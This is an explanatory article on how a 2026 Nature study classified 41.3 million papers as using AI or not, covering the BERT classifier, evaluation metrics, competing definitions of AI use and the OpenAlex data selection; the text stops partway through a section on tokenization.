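# How the Evans Nature study detected AI use in 41 million scientific papers

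## The study and the terms needed to follow it

In January 2026, *Nature* published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, a statistical study by Hao, Xu and two colleagues of how artificial intelligence has changed the natural sciences. They used a language model to sort 41.3 million research papers from 1980 to 2025 into those that use AI and those that do not, based only on each paper's title and abstract. They then compared the two groups of papers and the people who wrote them. They concluded that scientists who use AI have more successful careers than those who do not, but that AI research as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. The study counts as AI both chatbots and the machine-learning methods that scientists were using decades before them.

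Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li work in the electronic engineering department of Tsinghua University in Beijing. James Evans is a sociologist at the University of Chicago, where he directs the Knowledge Lab research group. Xu, Li and Evans launched the project and designed its outline, Hao analysed the data and prepared the figures, and all four wrote the text. Xu, Li and Evans are the corresponding authors, who answer questions about the work. Press accounts have tended to single out one leader. Zou (2026), in *Study says AI narrows research focus*, credits Li, while Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026) credits Evans and his colleagues. Evans declared a commercial affiliation with Google, which released the language model used in the sorting. According to the paper, Google had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision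 to publish.

*Nature* received the manuscript on 2 January 2025, accepted it on 14 November 2025 and published it online on 14 January 2026. The authors describe their database as of March 2025, two months after submission, so they evidently updated the data during the review. The count excludes papers published later in 2025.

The project began with the question of why science as a whole does not look more inventive if AI makes scientists more productive. Zou reports that AI was producing one celebrated breakthrough after another at a time when other research had documented a decline in disruptive discoveries across the disciplines. The researchers therefore studied how AI affects the individual scientists who use it and, separately, how it affects the range of questions that scientists collectively study.

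In the study, AI-adopting researchers, meaning those with at least one AI paper, publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as other researchers and receive 4.84 times as many citations. They lead their first research project 1.37 years sooner, after an expected 7.33 years instead of 8.70 (a paper's last author is treated as the project's leader). AI papers cover 4.63% less topical ground than an equal number of other papers. They also draw 22% less follow-on engagement, a measure of how often the papers that cite a given work also cite each other. All five figures are comparisons between groups, and Evans and his coauthors accept that they cannot fully establish that AI causes the differences.

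The natural reading of the article's phrase "3.02 times more papers" is "3.02 times as many", which is how the University of Chicago words it in its summary of the work. A strict reader could take the article's phrase to mean 4.02 times as many. In physics, researchers who use AI average 183 citations a year and those who do not average 51, according to Physics World.

### One label per paper

Each of these figures starts from a yes-or-no label on every paper. For topical ground and follow-on engagement, the authors directly compare papers labeled yes with papers labeled no. The findings about careers compare people, but the study has no separate information about who uses AI, such as laboratory surveys or records of the software people ran. A researcher counts as an AI adopter if at least one paper with their name on it is labeled yes. The authors divided 5.4 million researchers this way.

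The database records who wrote each paper, when it appeared and which later papers cite it, and none of this depends on the AI label. The label is the analysis's only information about AI use, so a labelling mistake affects every comparison that follows.

Having knowledgeable people read and label all 41.3 million papers would take centuries. Even at one minute for each title and abstract, the work would take about 688,000 hours, or some 344 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Having three people read each paper, so that two could outvote one who made a mistake, would take more than a thousand years. The study used human readers only to check the model, on 1,320 papers, or roughly one in every 31,000. Zhao (2026), in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, describes identifying the papers that had used AI as a major hurdle for the research.

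### Classifiers, BERT and fine-tuning

A program that does this kind of sorting is a *classifier*, which assigns a category to an input. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives sorting the mail and grading homework as everyday examples of classification. Here the input is the text of a title or an abstract, and the categories are AI and not AI. A *flagged* paper is one that the classifier puts in the AI category, whether or not it belongs there.

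The older way to build a text classifier is to write rules by hand. Ross (2025), in lecture slides for a course at the University of Edinburgh, gives the example of a filter that treats any message containing "Viagra", "Sildenafil" or "Cialis" as spam. Such rules take a lot of work to set up and maintain, and they miss many cases because they depend on a few keywords. For example, a list of AI terms containing "neural network" and "machine learning" would miss an abstract that mentions only "gradient boosting", which also belongs on the list. A list drawn up in 2010 would not have included "large language model". Adding a more general term such as "network" would catch more papers, but it would also bring in irrelevant ones, such as geology papers about networks of rivers.

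The alternative is to train a program to recognize the patterns from examples. Its builders collect texts already labeled with the right answer, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. Nobody has to list the telltale words, which Hao and colleagues give as an advantage over earlier work that relied on hand-picked terms.

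The researchers started from *BERT*, an already trained language model that Google released in 2018 and that turns text into numbers a classifier can use. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain that the training procedure hides a word in a sentence and the model has to predict it from the words on both sides. In "A neural ____ sorted the tissue scans", for example, the words before and after the gap all help to make "network" a good prediction. After a very large number of such exercises, the numbers that BERT produces for a word depend on the words around it. BERT therefore produces different numbers for "network" next to "neural" than for "network" next to "rivers", a distinction that a keyword list cannot make.

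BERT processes text in units called *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are usually single tokens, while a long technical term such as "immunohistochemistry" is split into several. The study set one maximum number of tokens for a title and another for an abstract, and its model does not process any text beyond those limits.

A model trained to predict hidden words needs further training before it can recognise an AI paper. *Fine-tuning* means adding a small classifier on top of such a model and training it further on labelled examples of one particular task. Because the model has already learned a good deal about what words mean, it has less left to learn than if it started from nothing. Fine-tuning still needs many labelled examples. The authors found hundreds of thousands without asking anyone to read a paper, which is one of the more inventive and more debatable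 parts of their method.

### Precision, recall and F1-score

A classifier can flag a paper that does not use AI, or fail to flag one that does. An invented example shows how to measure both errors. Out of 100 papers, 10 use AI. A classifier flags 12 papers, and 8 of them use AI.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other papers | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

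*Precision* is the share of flagged papers that are AI papers. The first column of the table shows that this is 8 out of 12, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of AI papers that the classifier flags, which is 8 out of 10, or 80%, as shown in the first row.

Precision usually falls as recall rises. A classifier that flags a paper only when the signs of AI use are overwhelming will flag few papers wrongly but miss many that did use AI. A more lenient classifier will catch more of those papers, but it will also make more false accusations. Which measure to favour depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In its online machine learning course, Google advises developers to focus on recall when missed cases are the more serious error, and on precision when it is very important that the flagged cases are right.

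The *F1-score* combines the two in one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the example, the F1-score is 2 × 0.667 × 0.8 ÷ 1.467, or 0.73. An ordinary average would give almost the same result here, but the F1 formula gives a low score when either precision or recall is very low. For instance, a classifier that flags all 100 papers has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, which gives an ordinary average of 0.55 and an F1-score of 0.18.

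The F1-score does not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. The classifier in the example flags 12 papers when there are 10 to find, an overcount of a fifth. If its precision were 80% and its recall 67%, it would undercount by about a sixth, but its F1-score would still be 0.73. The F1-score of 0.875 that the authors report for their own model therefore does not, alone, show whether the model finds too many AI papers or too few.

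### Why the base rate matters

Reporting only accuracy, the percentage of papers that the classifier gets right, can be misleading because a classifier can score well without finding any AI papers. In the example, accuracy is 94%, because the classifier labels 8 AI papers and 86 others correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would still score 90%. The problem gets worse as the thing sought gets rarer. Wellesley College teaches this with a classifier meant to help literary scholars find passages about smell. Labeling every paragraph "not about smell" gives an accuracy of 99.99% but finds none of the passages the scholars need.

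The *base rate* is the share of AI papers in the whole collection, which is 10% in the example. It affects precision as well as accuracy. The classifier in the example catches 8 in 10 AI papers and wrongly flags 4 in every 90 of the others. If the same classifier is used on 10,000 papers of which only 1% use AI, it finds 80 of the 100 AI papers, so recall is still 80%. It also wrongly flags 440 of the 9,900 others. Only 80 of the 520 flagged papers use AI, so precision drops from 67% to 15% because there are now far more ordinary papers for each AI paper.

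AI papers are rare in the *Nature* study too. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. The invented classifier would wrongly flag more than 4% of ordinary papers, so the study's model must have a much lower error rate on them. But at this scale even a very small error rate matters. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary paper in a thousand, about 41,000 of the flagged papers would be mistakes, or 13% of them. A precision figure therefore holds only for collections with a similar base rate, and precision measured on a sample applies to the full collection only if AI papers are about as rare in the sample.

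### The steps of the method

Hao and colleagues arrived at their findings through the following steps.

1. They settled what to count: papers that apply AI to a question in natural science, as opposed to papers that develop AI methods for their own sake.
2. From OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, they selected English-language journal and conference papers with a complete title and abstract in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. This gave them 41,298,433 papers.
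3. They built two classifiers on top of BERT, one for titles and one for abstracts, and averaged the outputs.
4. They fine-tuned both in two rounds. Papers from AI journals and conferences served as examples of AI papers, and a random sample of the remaining papers served as examples of the opposite.
5. They asked twelve people with experience of AI research to label 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers, and compared the two sets of labels.
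6. They ran the finished model over the whole collection and counted the flagged papers by discipline and by year.
7. They passed the labels on from papers to authors, and calculated the differences in output, citations, careers, topics and engagement.

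## Deciding what counts as AI use

The first step in sorting the papers is to decide what using AI means, and there is no agreed answer. Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, note that AI lacks a widely accepted definition and that people have applied the term to translation tools, clustering methods, expert systems and large language models alike. Two people who agree on which technologies are AI may still disagree about what a paper has to do with them. There are at least five possibilities:

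- The authors develop a new AI method, such as a faster way to train neural networks.
- They adapt an existing method to a scientific problem, for example by redesigning an image-recognition network so that it can read earthquake recordings.
- They use an existing method as a tool, such as standard software that counts cells in microscope images.
- They discuss AI or test it, as in a review of AI in radiology or a trial of how well a chatbot diagnoses rashes.
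- They use a chatbot to write text, write code or search the literature, in a study that otherwise has nothing to do with AI.

Which of these should count depends on the question. A study of whether AI makes scientists faster should include chatbots, since a biologist using one may get working code in an afternoon instead of a week. Adapted methods and tools matter more in a study of whether AI changes what scientists investigate. A paper that only discusses AI shows that its authors are interested in it, but not that they have used it.

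Castro-Torres and colleagues leave chatbot help out of their own count. They regard spellchecking, literature search and coding with a chatbot as shallow uses that probably have little effect on what scientists can discover. This is easier to accept for spellchecking than for coding, because the chatbot may write the analysis the result depends on. They also warn that the categories overlap. For example, a chemist who builds a new model to solve a chemistry problem is both developing and using AI in the same paper.

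### The four-mode framework

*Tracking AI's Scientific Anatomy* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2025) uses most of these distinctions to sort papers into four "modes". *Foundational* papers develop new AI methods, *Adaptation* papers modify AI models for a problem in a particular field, and *Tool* papers apply existing models to such a problem. *Discussion* papers refer to AI but do not use it in the research. There is no separate mode for chatbot help with writing.

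The same three researchers applied the framework to OpenAlex, the database behind the *Nature* study, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026). They first searched titles and abstracts for AI keywords, then removed retracted papers, non-English papers, papers without an abstract, and editorials and commentaries. To filter out irrelevant papers that matched the keywords, they used GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, and SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers, to judge each title and abstract by its overall meaning. Finally, they assigned each remaining paper to one of the four modes.

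They then dropped the Discussion papers, because these mention AI without using it. Their final dataset has 697,551 AI papers from 2004 to 2024. Dividing the shares they published gives about 50% Tool papers, 41% Adaptation papers and 9% Foundational papers. These percentages include computer science, so the natural sciences alone probably have a smaller share of Foundational papers.

The modes also differ in novelty. Among Tool papers, 27% ranked in the top tenth of their field for citing unusual combinations of journals, against 17% of Adaptation papers and 10% of papers without AI. Ding and colleagues caution that this difference may be largely built in, because a paper that applies computer vision to cell biology has to cite both fields. The order changes on another measure of novelty, whether a paper introduced a phrase that was new to science and that later papers took up. Among Tool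 papers, 18% did, compared with 23% of Adaptation papers and 22% of papers without AI. After adjustment for field, year, team size and other factors, Tool papers are 2 percentage points ahead of papers without AI, and Adaptation papers are 10 points ahead. A study that labeled papers only as using AI or not would average the modes together and miss the gap between them.

### A definition by example

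The *Nature* study uses a single label for AI papers. Hao and colleagues give no written rule for which techniques count as AI or what a paper must do with them to qualify. They describe their subject as "papers that augment research in natural science fields by adopting AI", which points to Tool and Adaptation papers in the four-mode framework. They left out computer science and mathematics, where most Foundational papers appear. The experts who checked the model's answers were asked only whether each paper was an AI paper.

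The study defines AI use through its training examples, which are papers from journals and conferences devoted to AI. It counts a paper as using AI if the paper's title and abstract read like those of the examples.

Other researchers have written down their definition of AI. *Bridging AI and Science* (2024) told a language model that AI generally refers to "intelligence exhibited by machines", including models and algorithms. The model then answered true or false to whether each paper solves a scientific problem and whether it uses an AI method. The definition is loose, since almost any software contains algorithms. But the second question is about use, so the answer should be false for a paper that only discusses AI.

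Learning from examples makes it harder for a classifier to separate papers that use AI from papers about AI. The two share much of their vocabulary, and AI venues publish reviews and evaluations as well as new methods. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), who include James Evans, found in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that the *Nature* classifier labels both kinds as AI. They ran the classifier on 848,750 papers by scientists who had taken part in a survey, and compared its labels with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model they had asked whether each paper involved AI or machine learning.

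The *Nature* classifier and Gemini agreed on 98.8% of papers, but high agreement is easy to reach when most papers have nothing to do with AI. Gemini rejected 20% of the papers that the classifier labeled as AI. Bao and colleagues examined these and found that the two differed mainly in their definition of AI use. Gemini accepted a paper only if AI was a method in the research, while the classifier also accepted papers about AI, such as one on how to regulate relations between humans and AI. Bao and colleagues preferred the broader definition because they wanted to measure scientists' familiarity with AI, and they called the research it covers "AI-engaged research".

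The 20% figure does not apply directly to the *Nature* study because the survey included social scientists, who probably write about AI as a social question more often than chemists or geologists do. Still, "AI-engaged" is a more accurate name than "AI-augmented" for the papers the classifier finds.

### The methods named in flagged papers

Hao and colleagues come closest to a written definition of AI use in a set of supplementary tables, which list the AI methods that flagged papers mention most often. They extracted phrases from the abstracts, counted those that name an AI technique, and ranked the top ten for each period. The table below shows the top five for the six disciplines combined, plus any older statistical methods lower in the top ten.

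| Period | Five most frequent methods, in order | Older statistical methods in places 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | Expert systems, artificial neural networks, knowledge bases, connectionist networks, principal component analysis | Maximum likelihood classifiers, logistic regression, generalized additive models, nonlinear regression |
| 1991–2000 | Artificial neural networks, principal component analysis, expert systems, knowledge bases, radial basis functions | Linear discriminant analysis, maximum likelihood classifiers, Markov chain Monte Carlo |
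| 2006–2010 | Support vector machines, artificial neural networks, principal component analysis, linear discriminant analysis, hidden Markov models | Markov chain Monte Carlo |
| 2016–2020 | Convolutional neural networks, support vector machines, random forests, principal component analysis, generative adversarial networks | Linear discriminant analysis |
| 2025 | Convolutional neural networks, support vector machines, large language models, random forests, Shapley additive explanations | Logistic regression |

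These methods have little in common. An expert system applies if-then rules written by specialists and need not learn from data. Principal component analysis condenses many overlapping measurements, such as hundreds of readings from one chemical sample, into a few summary variables. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient survives, from several measured factors. Markov chain Monte Carlo uses long runs of random sampling to approximate probabilities that are too complicated to calculate directly. A convolutional neural network, by contrast, is what most people would recognize as AI. It learns to pick out patterns in images from many examples.

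The lists for single disciplines also include statistical and mathematical methods. In chemistry, logistic regression is the most frequent method for 1980–1990, and principal component analysis is the most frequent in the next two periods. The physics lists for 2006–2015 include the random walk, a mathematical description of movement in random steps. The geology list for 2025 includes linear regression, which in its simplest form fits a straight line to data.

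A method's presence in these lists does not prove that it caused the flag. A team might use principal component analysis to tidy its data before training a neural network, and the model might have flagged the paper because of the neural network. But in one example from Hao and colleagues, an older method seems to have been enough. They present a 2006 brain-scan study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as a correctly identified AI paper. The words to which the model gave substantial weight include "independent component analysis", a statistical technique for separating a mixed signal into its sources, such as two voices in a recording.

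The model flags some papers that name such a method, but it must leave many others unflagged. Logistic regression is routine in medical research, and the collection contains 24.3 million medical papers. If the model flagged every paper that mentions it, the total would almost certainly be far above 310,957. Hao and colleagues do not report what share of the papers naming each method the model flags, so the boundary between flagged and unflagged papers is unknown.

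### Whether older statistical methods should count

There is a good case for counting principal component analysis and logistic regression as AI. Machine-learning courses teach both alongside neural networks, and all three work by adjusting numbers to fit data. Logistic regression is mathematically equivalent to a neural network with a single unit. The last layer of the study's own classifier amounts to a logistic regression on BERT's output, so anyone who excluded the technique would have to explain why it is AI there and not elsewhere.

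A study that starts in 1980 also needs a definition of AI that suits the whole period. Expert systems were a leading form of AI in the 1980s, though few people would build one today. A definition limited to deep learning would have left very little AI use to count before the 2010s, so the study could not have compared one era with another.

One argument against counting these methods as AI is their age. Karl Pearson described principal component analysis in 1901, and physicists published the first Markov chain Monte Carlo method in 1953, two years before anyone proposed the name "artificial intelligence". Another is that scientists use these methods for different purposes. A doctor who fits a logistic regression to find out how much smoking raises the risk of a stroke wants to estimate an effect, not to build a machine that makes predictions. Few people who read that "AI tools" advance careers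 would think of this doctor. If the AI group includes enough such papers, the study is partly comparing researchers who use a lot of statistics with researchers who use less.

Castro-Torres and colleagues instead treated these methods as conventional statistics. They listed 153 terms for linear models, including logistic regression, and 48 for other statistical methods, including principal component analysis. To choose the AI terms, they consulted four colleagues with backgrounds in sociology, archaeology, law and media studies. All four agreed that 60 of the 115 candidate terms were AI.

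Later, five coders judged whether the methods named in 911 abstracts were AI. Three of them judged each abstract, and they agreed 75.4% of the time. One difficult case was elastic net regularization, a form of regression that shrinks the influence of less useful variables. Some of the disagreement may come from the coders' varied training, but the example also shows that there is no sharp boundary between statistics and machine learning.

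Either choice is defensible if researchers apply it consistently. A weakness of defining AI use by example is that a paper's label depends on its wording as well as its method. Suppose two chemists run the same principal component analysis on the same samples. One writes that "machine learning" separated the samples, and the other credits "multivariate statistics". The first paper is probably more likely to be labeled as using AI, although the research is identical.

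### Five invented abstracts

The following examples, all invented, show how much the definitions disagree.

1. **Mortality risk.** "We trained a random forest on the records of 12,000 intensive-care patients to predict death within 30 days."
2. **Enzyme.** "Using the AlphaFold structure of a bacterial enzyme, we chose five mutations and measured how each affected its activity."
3. **Exam.** "We gave ChatGPT 300 questions from a medical licensing exam and compared its answers with the official key."
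4. **Editorial.** "Artificial intelligence will change cardiology, and journals need rules for its use."
5. **Bird survey.** "We counted ground-nesting birds on 40 islands over six summers." The authors had a chatbot polish their English but do not mention it.

None of the five develops or adapts an AI method, so a count restricted to such work would exclude them all. The table sorts them by the remaining definitions. Its last column is an estimate based on how the *Nature* model was trained and on its published examples, not on running the model.

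| Paper | AI as a research tool | AI discussed or tested | Chatbot help | Closest of the four modes | Likely label in the *Nature* study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk | Yes | No | No | Tool | AI |
| Enzyme | Yes | No | No | Tool | Uncertain |
| Exam | No | Yes | No | Discussion | AI |
| Editorial | No | Yes | No | Discussion | AI |
| Bird survey | No | No | Yes | None | Not AI |

The mortality paper is the easy case because it uses a random forest, one of the methods mentioned most often in flagged papers. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

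The enzyme paper depends on AI just as much, but less visibly. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a study of AlphaFold's effects on biology, reports that researchers gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predicted structures virtually overnight in July 2021. The enzyme team could download one of these like any other data, without running a model. The *Nature* classifier recognized the original AlphaFold paper, where the phrase "neural network" carried substantial weight. The enzyme abstract contains no such phrase, and it would contain no sign of AI if "AlphaFold structure" were replaced with "predicted structure".

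The exam paper tests ChatGPT rather than using it as a tool for medical research. A classifier based on vocabulary would probably not distinguish this paper from one that uses a language model to analyze patient records.

The editorial reports no research, and Ding and colleagues would remove it before classifying any papers. Hao and colleagues kept editorials and reviews in their main analysis if they had a complete abstract, which many editorials lack. They removed these pieces only to recheck whether AI papers receive more citations, and found that AI papers still did. The removed pieces made up 9.26% of the 27.4 million papers with complete reference records.

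The *Nature* model would therefore probably flag three of the five papers, only one of which uses AI to do research. It would miss the bird survey and might miss the enzyme study, which did use AI.

### AI use that the abstract does not mention

Hao and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, writing that their approach "misses subtle and unmentioned forms of AI use". Some papers do describe such uses, but only in the methods section, which their model does not take as input.

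Castro-Torres and colleagues compared abstracts with full texts for 347,522 articles from *PLOS ONE*, a journal that covers all the sciences. Their own system found AI methods in 2.1% of the articles when it used abstracts and 7.6% when it used full texts. In the life sciences, the figures were 1.6% and 7.1%. They did not check the full-text results for false positives, so some of the extra articles may be errors. They also think 7.6% is too high for science as a whole, because *PLOS ONE* mostly publishes quantitative research. Even so, the gap suggests that a classifier limited to titles and abstracts misses a good deal of the AI use that authors report.

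Reading the full text would not solve the problem of the bird survey, since its authors never mention the chatbot. Ding and colleagues report that they, too, cannot observe AI use for writing, editing or coming up with ideas. This matters most for the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The *Nature* study's AI papers from that period include those that name large language models as a method or a topic. But a paper written with a chatbot's help belongs to the group without AI if it does not otherwise involve AI, even if the chatbot saved its authors a lot of time.

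## Selecting the 41.3 million papers

The papers came from OpenAlex, a database launched in 2022 as the nonprofit successor to Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft had discontinued. OpenAlex inherited much of Microsoft's data, including many abstracts and the system of subject tags that the *Nature* study uses to assign papers to disciplines.

Hao and colleagues narrowed the database down as follows.

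| Selection | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Everything in OpenAlex as of March 2025 | 265.7 million |
| English-language journal and conference papers, 1980–2025 | 66,117,158 |
| Papers with a complete title and abstract | No separate count |
| Papers in at least one of six natural-science disciplines | 41,298,433 |

About 16% of the records remain at the end. The paper does not make clear whether the 66.1 million includes papers without an abstract. If it does, the 24.8 million papers dropped afterwards include both papers with missing text and papers from other disciplines. Otherwise, they are all from other disciplines.

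### How a paper gets its disciplines

The database is too large to classify by hand, so OpenAlex assigns subjects by machine. The study calls the subjects it used "topics" and describes them as Wikipedia article titles arranged in a hierarchy. This description fits an older OpenAlex system called *concepts*, not the newer one that OpenAlex calls *topics*. According to the OpenAlex help page *Concepts (deprecated)*, there are about 65,000 concepts on six levels, from broad ones such as computer science to very narrow ones. A classifier used each work's title, abstract and other details to score every concept. When OpenAlex assigned a narrow concept, it also attached all the broader concepts above it, some with a score of zero.

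Hao and colleagues followed each paper's tags up the hierarchy to 19 broad disciplines. If a paper is tagged "tumor" and "convolutional neural network", for example, the first tag leads to medicine and the second to computer science, so the paper belongs to both. They kept every paper whose tags led to at least one of the study's six disciplines.

| Discipline | Papers | Share of the 41.3 million |
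|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 24,315,342 | 58.9% |
| Biology | 18,392,040 | 44.5% |
| Physics | 5,138,488 | 12.4% |
| Materials science | 4,755,717 | 11.5% |
| Chemistry | 4,209,771 | 10.2% |
| Geology | 2,380,666 | 5.8% |

The shares, calculated here from the published counts, add up to 143%. The six counts total 59,192,024, so the average paper belongs to 1.43 disciplines. If no paper belonged to more than two, 17.9 million papers, or 43%, would belong to two. Results for different disciplines therefore include some of the same papers.

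At least 24.8 million of the papers, or 60% of the collection, are in medicine, biology or both, and in no other field. The other four fields (physics, materials science, chemistry and geology) have 16.5 million entries in total, so they cover at most 16.5 million papers. Any overall figure that gives each paper equal weight therefore mostly reflects medicine and biology.

OpenAlex retired the concepts because they were hard to maintain and unevenly accurate, especially at the narrow levels. OpenAlex's *Topics* compares them with the newer system and describes them as "high recall, low precision", so many papers carried tags for subjects they were not really about. For example, an economist's paper on drug prices could enter the study through a stray "medicine" tag, even if it was also tagged "economics". About 15% of works had no concept at all, although the figure is probably lower for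 papers with an English abstract, which gave the classifier more information.

OpenAlex's newer topics have also had problems, but these matter less here because the study used the newer subfields only for side analyses, such as checking whether AI papers cover less ground within each subfield. In October 2026, OpenAlex replaced the classifier that assigns topics. In a test on random works, the old classifier chose the same field as two AI judges 44.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for its replacement. The test favors the new classifier, which was built to match a work's text, and the old one did worst on works without an abstract or not in English. On preprints whose authors had chosen a category, the gap was much smaller, at 75% for the old classifier and 83% for the new one.

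### Why computer science and mathematics are missing

Hao and colleagues left out the two disciplines where most new AI methods appear because they wanted to measure how AI affects other sciences, apart from AI's own development. If they had included computer science, the AI group would have contained many computer scientists, who have their own publishing and citing habits. A difference between the groups could then have reflected those habits instead of the use of AI.

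Despite the exclusion of computer science, a paper tagged in both computer science and biology stays in because of its biology tag. This is sensible, since an abstract that mentions a neural network is likely to get a computer science tag whatever its subject. Excluding every paper with that tag would have removed much of the research the study was meant to examine.

However, the selection also includes some papers about AI methods. For example, a paper that presents a new training algorithm and tests it on tumor images may get a medicine tag. More than 26,000 papers from AI journals and conferences belong to at least one of the six disciplines, and some may remain among the flagged papers. If the selection included 100,000 papers on AI methods, they would make up only 0.24% of the collection but could account for almost a third of the 310,957 flagged papers.

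The *Nature* article gives no reason for leaving out engineering, environmental science and geography, which are also among the 19 disciplines. The first preprint, *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, December 2024), grouped engineering with computer science and mathematics as a source of new AI methods. With those three disciplines left out, a study that uses AI to predict floods or detect cracks in bridges is included only if it also has a tag from one of the six chosen disciplines.

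### The English-only rule

The study's version of BERT was trained on English text, so papers in other languages would have needed a different model. At the time, OpenAlex used software to detect a paper's language from its abstract, or from its title if there was no abstract. An article written in Portuguese with an English abstract could therefore count as English. This does little harm to the sorting, because the classifier doesn't use the article's full text.

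Excluding papers without English abstracts affects the comparisons between researchers. A Brazilian doctor who publishes half of her papers in Portuguese, without English abstracts, appears half as productive as she is. If her only AI paper is one of those, the study counts her as not using AI. The overall effect depends on whether scientists are more likely to publish in English when they use AI. If they are, the exclusion makes AI look more common than it is in science worldwide and hides more of the output of scientists who don't use it.

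### Missing abstracts

Some papers, such as short letters, never had an abstract. Others have one that OpenAlex is not allowed to share. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) found that OpenAlex had abstracts for 83% of recent journal articles in October 2024. It also described how two of the largest publishers had theirs taken down. OpenAlex removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's subscription articles in November 2022 and began removing Elsevier's in November 2024. Kramer estimated that the Elsevier removal would affect up to 11.5 million abstracts.

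OpenAlex is missing abstracts from prominent journals. In *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*, a forum thread started by Augustyn (2023), users complained that abstracts from journals such as *Nature* had disappeared. An OpenAlex developer replied that most of the deleted abstracts came from Microsoft's database and had no open license. Library Learning Space (2025), a library news site, reported that only 22.5% of Elsevier articles from 2022–2024 still had an abstract in OpenAlex.

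The study's data date from March 2025, after both removals. Unless Hao and colleagues kept abstracts from an earlier copy, their collection lacks many subscription articles from the two publishers and leans toward open-access research. The study excludes any paper without an abstract, even if its title contains "neural network". Nobody knows whether AI is more or less common in the missing papers. Running the study's title classifier on them could help answer this, since it does not need an abstract.

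### Faulty abstracts

The text in OpenAlex's abstract field is not always a usable abstract. *One in Eight OpenAlex Abstracts Has Integrity Issues* (Kim, Holst and Ginis, 2026) examined 10,000 random English-language journal articles and found a problem in 12% of them. The most common fault was too little content, often because OpenAlex had stored only the conclusion of a medical abstract. Other records contained citation details, a passage from the introduction, a cookie notice or text cut off after exactly 200 characters.

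The 12% depends on how strict the judge is. Two people and two AI models first rated 1,000 of the abstracts. One person rejected 6.8% and the other 23.1%. The two people then discussed their disagreements and settled on common rules. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, applied those rules to all 10,000 abstracts. It agreed with the two people's final decisions on 96% of the first 1,000.

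At the same rate, about 5 million of the study's papers would have a faulty abstract. The study required complete abstracts, which may have removed some of these papers, but Hao and colleagues do not explain how they tested for completeness. A simple check for missing text would not catch a cookie notice. An abstract stored with only its conclusion is a particular problem for the classifier, because authors usually name their methods earlier. The title may still show that the paper used AI, but titles often omit the method.

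Kim and colleagues found faults in 20.5% of abstracts from before 2000 but only 6.5% of those from 2020–2025. The classifier may therefore miss more AI papers from the early years, which would make the growth of AI look steeper than it was. The effect is probably small. If AI papers have faulty abstracts as often as other papers do, then even missing every AI paper with a faulty abstract would overstate the growth between the two periods by only about 18%, whereas the study reports that the share of AI papers rose more than tenfold in every discipline.

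### Why the first preprint had 67.9 million papers

The first preprint used 67,930,490 papers, 64% more than the published article, although it covered a slightly shorter period. Its starting pool of journal and conference papers was also larger, at 109.8 million compared with 66.1 million. The *Nature* article does not explain the drop, but it describes its pool as English-language papers, and the preprint does not. The removal of Elsevier's abstracts may also have contributed, if the authors downloaded the preprint's data before November 2024.

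Changes to the pool seem to explain most of the drop, because the six disciplines make up 62% of the pool in both versions. The counts for the individual disciplines fit this explanation less well. The total fell by 39%, but medicine fell by only 11%, biology by 14% and materials science, which fell the most, by 24%.

The difference lies in the overlap between disciplines. The preprint's six counts add up to 68.9 million, or 1.01 disciplines per paper, compared with 1.43 in the published article. Yet both versions use almost the same words to describe how disciplines were assigned. The authors may have changed the procedure without saying so, or they may have counted some papers more than once in the preprint's total. If the disciplines overlapped as much as in the published article, about 48 million different papers would be enough to produce the preprint's six counts.

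### A collection that ends in March 2025

The collection has 4,797,614 papers from 2023 onward, which Hao and colleagues call the generative AI era. That is 11.6% of the total, so the study's overall figures mainly describe science before ChatGPT. Research takes time to write up and pass peer review, so even the newest papers are somewhat behind the technology, and many from early 2025 report work done in 2024 or earlier.

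The selection would be difficult to repeat with current data. OpenAlex released a rebuilt database in November 2025, and *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, from the Göttingen university library, reports that some records lost information about authors' institutions around that time. OpenAlex has also stopped assigning concepts to new works. Anyone who wants to extend the study to 2026 will have to assign disciplines in another way, and should apply the new method to the older papers too. Otherwise, a change in the share of AI papers could simply reflect a change in which papers count as natural science.

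## How the model scores a title and an abstract

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of BERT, one on titles and one on abstracts. Each copy gives a paper a score between 0 and 1, and the label depends on the average of the two scores.

An invented medical paper shows how the calculation works. Its title is "Early warning signs of kidney failure after heart surgery", and its abstract includes the sentence "We trained a gradient boosting model on blood tests from 8,000 patients." Gradient boosting is a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The paper uses AI but mentions it only in the abstract.

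### From words to tokens

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. The study used the "BERT-base-uncased" version, whose tokenizer turns capitals into lower-case letters. Each of the nine words in the kidney title is common enough to have its own token. The tokenizer also adds a marker at each end of the text, which makes eleven tokens.

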